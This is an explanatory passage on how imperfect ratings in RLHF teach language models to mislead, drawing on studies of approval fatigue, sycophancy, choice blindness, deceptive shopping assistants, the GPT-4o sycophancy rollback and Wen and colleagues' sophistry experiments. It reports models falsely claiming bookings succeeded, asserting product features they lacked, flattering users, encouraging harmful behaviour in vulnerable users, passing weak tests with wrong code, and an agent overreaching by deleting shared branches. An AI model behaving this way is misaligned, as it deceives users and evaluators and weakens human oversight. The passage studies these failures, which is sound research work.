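The researchers told models to minimise the tax, and also gave them a version with the two rates swapped. If a model always interpreted the sentence the same way, the tax would be lower in one version and higher in the other. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to switch to whichever interpretation lowered the tax.

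An evaluator who saw only one of these answers would find little to object to, because each reading is grammatical and the sum is correct. Only someone who compared both versions would notice the inconsistency. Ambiguity can therefore keep even an evaluator with time and expertise from noticing that an answer isn't what the user intended.

Choi and colleagues supplied the conflicting goal themselves, and several models did not exploit the word "some". They also did not ask people to rate the answers, so their results show that models can use a loophole but not how often evaluators would let it pass. Someone who had asked for rings and received one would surely notice, but an evaluator whose checklist covered only whether the assistant had handed over any rings might not.

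### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Users of AI agents can sometimes check the method as well as the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

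Anthropic takes a rate this high as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It also acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful review would produce a high rate too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves only the 970 harmless ones, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who pays no attention and approves 97% of requests at random lets through about 29 of the 30 harmful ones.

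| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 941 of 970 | 29 of 30 | 97% |

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of commands, so they evidently do not approve everything. But the gap does not prove that they review commands carelessly, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

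An experiment with a known right answer provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Once per session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 86.4% approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

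The decline fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous command, but developers may approve such commands at a rate other than 86.4% in their own projects.

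Real requests can also be harder to judge than an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic describes agents that try to help but go further than the user would want, and notes that such an action "looks like reasonable problem-solving". In one case, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (outdated copies of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The command fits the words of the request, so a user who glances at it may approve it. To refuse it, they would have to notice where the branches were and remember what they had meant.

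### Maintainers who reject code that passes its tests

People do not always accept an output that appears to work. In a March 2026 study, METR had four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers are the programmers who look after a project and decide which changes to accept. The changes were written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an AI agent a real software problem and runs automated tests on its solution.

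The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests and asked whether they would accept each one or request further work. To allow for differences in taste, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided every AI score by that rate. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

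After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when a maintainer had to approve the change than when it only had to pass the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for untidy code or for not following the project's standards, and others because they thought the change broke something else or did not solve the original problem.

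The first kind of rejection resembles the cases earlier in this section because the program works but the way it was written breaks the project's rules. But these reviewers could see the breach because they were reviewing the code itself, and they knew their projects' standards well. A user approving single commands in the middle of another task has neither advantage.

The maintainers' rejections may not all be caught errors, because they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. On average, they judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptance. Some of the rejections may reflect personal taste or changed standards. METR also had no independent assessment of the code, so it could not count faulty changes that the maintainers approved.

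The AI agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually can. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR cautions that newer ones might do better. The conditions also favoured careful review. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and the human-written changes in the sample averaged about 17 lines, short enough to read in full.

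## How mistaken ratings change the model trained on them

In RLHF, approving an output makes similar outputs more likely, whether or not the approval was deserved. The size of the increase depends on how the reward model turns ratings into scores and how strongly the developer trains the language model to get high scores.

### From choices to scores, and from scores to outputs

Reward models usually turn evaluators' choices between two outputs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output *y* a score r(*y*) and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

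P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(r(*y*) − r(*y′*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(*y′*) − r(*y*)))

If two outputs have equal scores, evaluators should choose each half the time. A lead of 0.5 means they choose the higher-scoring output 62% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the evaluators' choices as closely as possible, whether or not those choices are correct. If 62% of evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one, the wrong answer will score about 0.5 higher.

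When the developer then trains the language model on these scores, a number called β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible result of this training has a simple form:

new probability of *y* = old probability of *y* × exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a light penalty, so differences in reward count for more. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

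Suppose the starting model gives a correct, hedged answer 60% of the time and a wrong, confident one 40% of the time. Their rewards are 0 and 0.5, and β is 0.25:

- **Correct answer:** 0.6 × exp(0) = 0.6
- **Wrong answer:** 0.4 × exp(0.5/0.25) = 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96

The wrong answer's new probability is 2.96 / (0.6 + 2.96), or about 83%. Only 62% of evaluators preferred it, but the trained model gives it five times out of six. The result depends heavily on β:

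| β | Probability of the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

The effect of mistaken ratings also depends on how often the starting model gives the wrong answer. If it does so only 1% of the time, training with β at 0.25 raises this to just 7%. Mistaken ratings therefore have less effect on a model that already answers a question reliably, but with a lighter penalty, such as β at 0.1, the rate would still rise from 1% to 60%.

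### Why systematic errors do more damage than random ones

Imagine ten questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and 100 comparisons per question. Evaluators make 160 errors in total.

Suppose raters choose between a correct and a wrong answer to each of ten questions, with 100 votes per question, and 160 of the 1,000 votes are mistaken. If the errors are spread evenly, the correct answer wins every question by 84 votes to 16. The reward model still ranks it first on all ten questions, but by a smaller margin than it should. If all the errors instead fall on two questions with especially convincing wrong answers, the wrong answer wins each of those by 80 votes to 20. If the model initially gave the wrong answer to one of these questions 40% of the time, training with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.25 raises that to above 99%.

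The overall error rate is 16% in both cases. More ratings would not fix the two bad questions, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how evaluators' preferences affect training when a user states a false belief. They pair each possible response that agrees with the user with each one that corrects the user. If evaluators prefer the agreeing response with probability *p*, the pair's log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is positive when *p* is above one half. If evaluators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds across pairs are positive. In that case, light training on the reward makes the model agree more often.

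Evaluators with this bias may reward agreement with users on either side of a dispute. A dataset that covers both sides evenly can therefore still teach the model to agree with users.

Evaluators can choose agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds of choosing it are negative. Suppose they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative because agreement loses so heavily in the tenth pair. With a heavy penalty, training would make the model agree a little less. With a lighter penalty (β = 0.25), it would favour the nine agreeing responses that usually win and drop the absurd one. If the model agreed 40% of the time before training, it would agree about 75% of the time afterwards. Shapira and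 colleagues warn that this can happen, because under strong training the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average.

Evaluators may favour agreement because they like responses that feel supportive, which is consistent with the preference Sharma and colleagues found for responses that match the user's beliefs. They may also share the user's misconception.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

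They then generated new responses without these instructions and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing from more responses increased the share that agreed with the user's mistake, while on other prompts it reduced that share.

The reward models favoured correction on about two-thirds of the prompts, and on those, more selection made the answers more truthful. An average over all prompts could hide the danger in the rest.

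Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for agreeing responses. In the two-answer example, subtracting 0.5 from the wrong answer's reward would keep that answer's probability at 40%. They did not test this penalty in training. It would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

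### Annotators who defend a choice they did not make

Training a reward model also relies on the assumption that an evaluator's choice reflects a fairly stable preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by secretly reversing people's choices. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a reversal "choice blindness". In the original choice blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants detected only 13% of the swaps at the time.

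Wu recruited 50 annotators through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a dataset that Anthropic collected for RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

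The annotators did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The annotator chose a response explaining that Venus shines in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed the rejected response instead, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The annotator praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

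Most of the justifications were less striking:

| Justification | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen response | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the rejected response on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the response originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Too vague to match to either response | 71 (35.5%) |

Only about a fifth of the swaps led annotators to defend the response they had rejected. Those who gave reasons for their original choice may have been writing from memory without rereading the page. Eleven annotators objected to at least one swap, and nine others noticed the trick but described it only in a questionnaire afterwards.

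The result is evidence that a sensible written justification doesn't confirm that the annotator meant to choose that response, though the sample is small and many rating platforms never ask for reasons. The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because ordinary platforms don't swap the responses after a choice, and the annotator's original click would have become the label.

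Wu also reports that the 50 annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while random choice would give 50%. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since many pairs are close in quality and people have different tastes. Either way, one person's label is weak evidence of which response is better.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random share of them in the same dataset, which has 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. He trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and Gemma-2-2B with about 2 billion.

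Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. For the smaller model, accuracy fell much more slowly than the labels deteriorated:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
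| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

With 10% of labels reversed, the reward model ranked about one pair in nine differently, but its accuracy hardly changed. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem. This accuracy also measures agreement with human choices, not gold labels, so a reward model scores higher when it copies the annotators' mistakes.

Wu emphasises another measure, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. This gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. If every gap halves, the effect on the language model is the same as doubling β, so training becomes weaker but doesn't turn towards wrong answers. The correct answer also kept its lead in the earlier example with evenly spread errors.

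Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. Wu again reversed 30% of labels, choosing the pairs that were either easiest or hardest for the reward model to separate. Reversing the easy pairs changed the smaller model's ranking of 23% of test pairs. Reversing the hard ones changed 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Evaluators also seem most likely to make mistakes on close comparisons, so a low overall error rate may do more harm than one would expect.

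The last experiment tested whether poor reward models choose poor responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu had each damaged reward model choose the response it scored highest from groups of up to 64, then scored those choices with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. Choosing with that clean model improved this score by 0.335. Choosing with a model trained with half of the labels reversed was essentially no better than choosing at random.

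Reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information in them, so this failure is expected. But the reward models trained on these labels still gave higher scores to the outputs they chose as the groups grew, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any eight among them. A rising training score is therefore poor evidence that the outputs are improving.

The experiment has other limits. Wu's gold standard is itself a reward model trained on human choices. He selected among finished responses instead of training a language model with RLHF. Companies also usually use much larger reward models than his, and these may cope better with wrong labels.

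### Training on a customer's satisfaction

The errors Wu introduced were artificial. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined models whose ratings were wrong because the evaluator could not check the models' claims, a more natural source of error. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that shows no regard for truth.

The models acted as shopping assistants. A customer saw three products and their prices, and asked which had a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant had a list of the products' features, which the customer could not see. The customer decided what to buy and rated the conversation before learning whether the product was suitable.

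These models come from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people, to play the customer and compare pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of task and trained two smaller Llama models on them.

*Machine Bullshit* then measured how often the assistants claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

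| What the assistant's list showed | Claimed the product had the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature was not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Results for the older Llama-2-7B were similar. In one conversation, a customer needed a television with an OLED display. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7B replied that two of the three products had no display type listed and the third was not OLED. After RLHF, it said the first two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which implied an OLED display without evidence.

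Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products, and treated the probability a model gave to each answer as its belief. They defined a Bullshit Index as 1 minus the size of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims, so 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs (or consistently contradict them) and 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. They conclude that the models had largely stopped reporting the facts, even though they had not become much more confused about them.

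A language model also classified the assistants' claims. People only checked an AI judge's labels for vaguer faults, such as empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths. The judge matched the majority of people 70–90% of the time, but the people agreed poorly with each other. The increase in false claims about features is more convincing than the results for the vaguer faults, because a product either has a listed feature or does not.

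The earlier paper included a separate test with 200 real participants, who used pre-written assistant responses to choose products in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings. The others used one trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after they learned whether the product was suitable:

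| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before participants knew the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after they knew it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

Before participants knew the outcome, they liked the two assistants about equally, so an annotator rating the conversations then would have had little reason to prefer the more honest one. Liang and colleagues collected their immediate training ratings at this stage, as many developers do.

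These experiments trained small models on a narrow task in which optimistic claims were especially rewarding, using ratings from a simulated evaluator that could not see the facts. They are good evidence that such ratings can teach a model to make false claims, but they cannot show how often this happens when companies train general assistants on many tasks and kinds of feedback.

### When users supply the ratings

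Paid annotators usually follow written instructions to compare two responses to a prompt someone else wrote. Users often click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response to their own question. These clicks cost the company almost nothing and cover what people actually use the product for. Users also know what they wanted, while annotators often have to guess.

But users are more prone than annotators to some rating mistakes. Someone who holds a false belief is more likely than an annotator who doesn't to rate agreement with it highly. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, though they have not tested this. A user's message may also contain clues to what that user likes to hear, whereas a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its response. The difference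 is smaller in some projects, where annotators rate their own conversations with the model.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce more responses like those the users gave a thumbs-up and fewer like those they gave a thumbs-down. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

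In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use or violent urges. Only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A developer who sampled ordinary conversations would probably not have noticed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed almost no change.

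The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Williams and colleagues had no real users and chose tasks in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, so their results are best read as an early warning about an incentive rather than a measurement of what deployed assistants did.

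The following year, a widely used OpenAI product had this kind of problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

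In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second explanation, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 0.4 on the primary reward but trails it by 1 on the reward from users' clicks. If the primary reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.12. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.16. If the model initially gives the flattering answer 40% of the time and β is 0.25, training would reduce that share to 29% in the first case and raise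 it to 56% in the second.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before releasing the update, OpenAI asked testers to focus on the model's tone and style but did not tell them to look for sycophancy. Some testers reported that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI went ahead with the release after its other evaluations did not catch the problem and users responded well to the update in A/B tests, in which different groups try different versions.

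The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward, because the tests and the reward both relied on what users liked in the short term. If training on clicks made the model more flattering, users who enjoyed the flattery would also improve the A/B results. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence, but they were vague and therefore harder to weigh against a positive number.

This is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong. The company had good grounds to suspect the clicks, but it has not published an experiment that repeats the training without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change the clicks caused. OpenAI also pointed out that the clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

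### How far automatic checks remove the problem

On some tasks, a developer can check the answer instead of using ratings, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a result with a known solution, so a confident tone doesn't increase the reward. If the correct answer in the first example gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, training with β at 0.25 raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to about 99%.

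This works only as well as the check does. Shapira and colleagues attribute a biased reward in such a setting to a misspecified check, since a proper check would separate good outputs from bad ones. If the tests miss the fault in the wrong answer, both answers receive a reward of 1 and the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. If the developer also rewards style, and evaluators' ratings give the wrong answer an extra 0.5, its probability rises to 83% again.

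An output can also pass a check without doing the task, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated or when maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. Training on results alone can reward both kinds of output. Checking only the final answer leaves the explanation unexamined, so a model can earn full reward for a correct result with a bad argument.

Many tasks, such as giving advice about a quarrel or deciding what to leave out of a summary, can't be checked with a test suite. Developers can have another language model rate the outputs, which is cheaper than paying people, but that model has its own weaknesses. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always detected the error, while the other six accepted the false statement 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead told models that the other response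 was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median of the 13 models with valid results changed its choice 91% of the time.

Training doesn't usually put this kind of pressure on a judge, so 91% is not an error rate for AI ratings. But an output can contain persuasive language too, and a judge swayed by it may reward the same convincing mistakes that people reward. Automatic checks remove this risk only for the parts of a task they test.

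## The experiment on time-limited judges and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues used human judges, whereas several experiments in the previous section used simulated customers, simulated users or reward models. They trained language models with RLHF, gave the outputs to judges who had a few minutes for each, and compared the verdicts with gold labels. The judges approved more outputs after the training, although the models were hardly any more accurate.

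The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A year later, ICLR's blog track published a critique by three researchers who had inspected the code. They found that the models had been trained without most of the text they needed.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it, but only the choice counted towards correctness.

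The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that puzzle.

The researchers used Meta's Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Each has about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026. They first trained Llama to imitate 531 answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. These were the "before" models. They then applied RLHF with a common algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), using one of three training rewards:

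- **Task-specific reward, for reading.** A reward model learned from 8,525 examples of how people had rated arguments for an answer. The ratings came from an earlier study of AI debate, whose evaluators had no time limit.
- **General reward, for reading.** A reward model learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.
- **Simple tests, for programming.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the "before" model's programs passed most often.

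The programming reward was modeled on how the judges had checked programs in a pilot study. They had mostly written simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program, without large numbers or other complicated inputs.

### The judges, their time and their pay

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task and 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, for the programming task. After a practice round of ten items each, they kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They dropped readers who were often wrong, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and programmers who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts. The remaining judges were probably harder to fool than the anonymous voters on Chatbot Arena.

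Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so most readers can only have searched for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs, but the web page stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot.

A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For programmers, the payment also depended on the confidence they stated:

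| Stated confidence | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

These payments gave programmers no reason to favour approval, since a correct rejection earned as much as a correct approval. But they encouraged programmers to overstate their confidence. A programmer with a 60% chance of being right could expect $5.80 by claiming full confidence, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities.

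The study used 250 questions for each task. On 200 of them, the models before and after RLHF were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to represent the full range of questions. No judge saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

### More approval without more correct answers

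| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Wen and colleagues report that false positives rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures match the table if they are percentage points. The reading figure is for the task-specific reward; with the general reward, the rise was 23.5 points. In all three cases, judges approved wrong outputs about one and a half times as often as before.

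Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points. This makes it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Let *C* be the share of all outputs that are correct, *a* the share that are correct and win approval, and *b* the share that are wrong and win approval. Then:

approval rate = *a* + *b*

evaluation error rate = (*C* − *a*) + *b*

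Adding the two lines gives *C* + 2*b*, so:

change in *b* = (change in approval + change in error − change in *C*) / 2

For the general reward, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. The same is true of programming if correctness stayed level, since approval and error both rose by about 14 points.

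With the task-specific reward, by contrast, error rose much more than approval. If correctness again stayed level, then for every 100 outputs, judges approved about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer correct ones. After RLHF, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, which suggests that three minutes was too little for many of these questions.

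The false positive rates rest on small samples, probably about 100 questions per comparison, because they count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With one verdict per question, the difference between two rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

### Checks on the judges and the reward

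Wen and colleagues compared each judge's error rate before and after RLHF to check whether a few gullible judges had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three cases, though only narrowly for the ten programmers (p = 0.049).

The judges also do not seem to have tried less hard. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on programs the model wrote after RLHF and 540 on those it wrote before. They also wrote slightly more tests for the later programs, and the tests were more varied. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, but this is weak evidence because anyone who needed more time would also have had to stop then.

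In another check, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect rewards, rewarding Llama only for correct answers and Deepseek-Coder only for programs that passed every test. They then gave judges 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than with the original rewards.

In the reading task, this reward did not encourage better explanations. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "unsure". In programming, the judges became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better. The control suggests that the false positives depended on what the researchers rewarded and did not follow automatically from using PPO. It also shows that the training code could improve a model, but it does not show that the code supplied everything the model needed in the original runs.

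### How the wrong outputs became more convincing

Before RLHF, the model often argued badly for wrong answers to reading questions. In one case, it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and any errors of cause and effect were harder to notice.

Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more persuasive. On a question about a character called Park, a judge thought the earlier version's evidence did not support its answer. When the trained version defended the same wrong answer, the judge accepted that the evidence "directly states that Park's disguise was so good".

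Real quotations can mislead too. For one story, the question was whether beings called the Belphins were robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the alien race and selected passages to support it. Judges saw through the earlier version's selection but thought the trained model had provided the evidence they needed. To catch the error, a judge would have had to find the parts of the story that the argument left out, because the quotations themselves were genuine.

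In the programming task, the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. For one puzzle, the judge approved the trained model's program, which passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The judge rejected the earlier model's program because it failed the first test, although it passed 58.3% of the official ones.

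The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. Judges who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests.

Judges often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reaches past the end of a list. In one puzzle, the program had to work out whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and judges spotted this easily. The trained model's program had no such obvious weakness, and it passed all five tests a judge wrote for it even though it was wrong.

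Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from the reward to pass simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests, so a program that handles easy inputs passes both. The model need not have learned anything about the judges. Under either explanation, the result is equally bad for a developer who relies on the judges' approval.

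### Unintended sophistry and the failed probe

Wen and colleagues distinguish unintended sophistry from intended sophistry, or I-Sophistry, in which researchers deliberately cause a model to mislead, for example by instructing it to deceive, training it on misleading examples or designing a reward that favours misleading behaviour. They classify the study by Sharma and colleagues as I-Sophistry. Its main experiments used natural prompts, but according to Wen and colleagues, its tests with people used a prompt that explicitly told the model to deceive them.

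The difference matters for detecting misleading outputs automatically, because a detector may work only on the artificial kind. Wen and colleagues tested this with a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used on a "sleeper agent". Hubinger and colleagues had trained that model to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared.

The method is called probing. It looks for a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

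1. Give the model two short exchanges that ask whether it is a helpful AI. One has the answer "yes" and the other "no".
2. Record the activations at one of the model's intermediate layers for each exchange, and subtract one set from the other. The difference serves as a detector.
3. Record the activations for a program the model has written and measure how strongly they match the detector.

On the sleeper agent, this gave an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen flawed program had a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one 99.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues made the detector more powerful by adding a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. The detector still did little better than guessing on the programs that their own model wrote after RLHF.

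They conclude that success at detecting intended sophistry is a poor predictor of success at detecting the unintended kind. The experiment supports this for one family of probes on one small programming model, but it does not show that the model was hiding its mistakes. The sleeper agent has two ways of behaving, and a trigger switches between them, so there is a clear internal difference for a probe to detect. A small model that writes a wrong program may be going through the same internal process as when it writes a correct one. If its internal activity doesn't reflect the error, no probe of this kind can detect it.

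### Training without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, began by trying to extend the study. They reran the reading task with the general reward and got a similar result, in which the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The "before" model that Wen and colleagues had released also chose B for 88.5% of questions. Wen's group had not known about this.

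The critics traced the problem to the length of the passages. The code cut off each story after about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but the passages could have been more than eight times as long.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each full story, its shortened version and the question. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to settle the answer. This is an AI's judgement, but GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it could probably recognise the relevant evidence. In most cases, therefore, the model could only guess and make its guess sound good.

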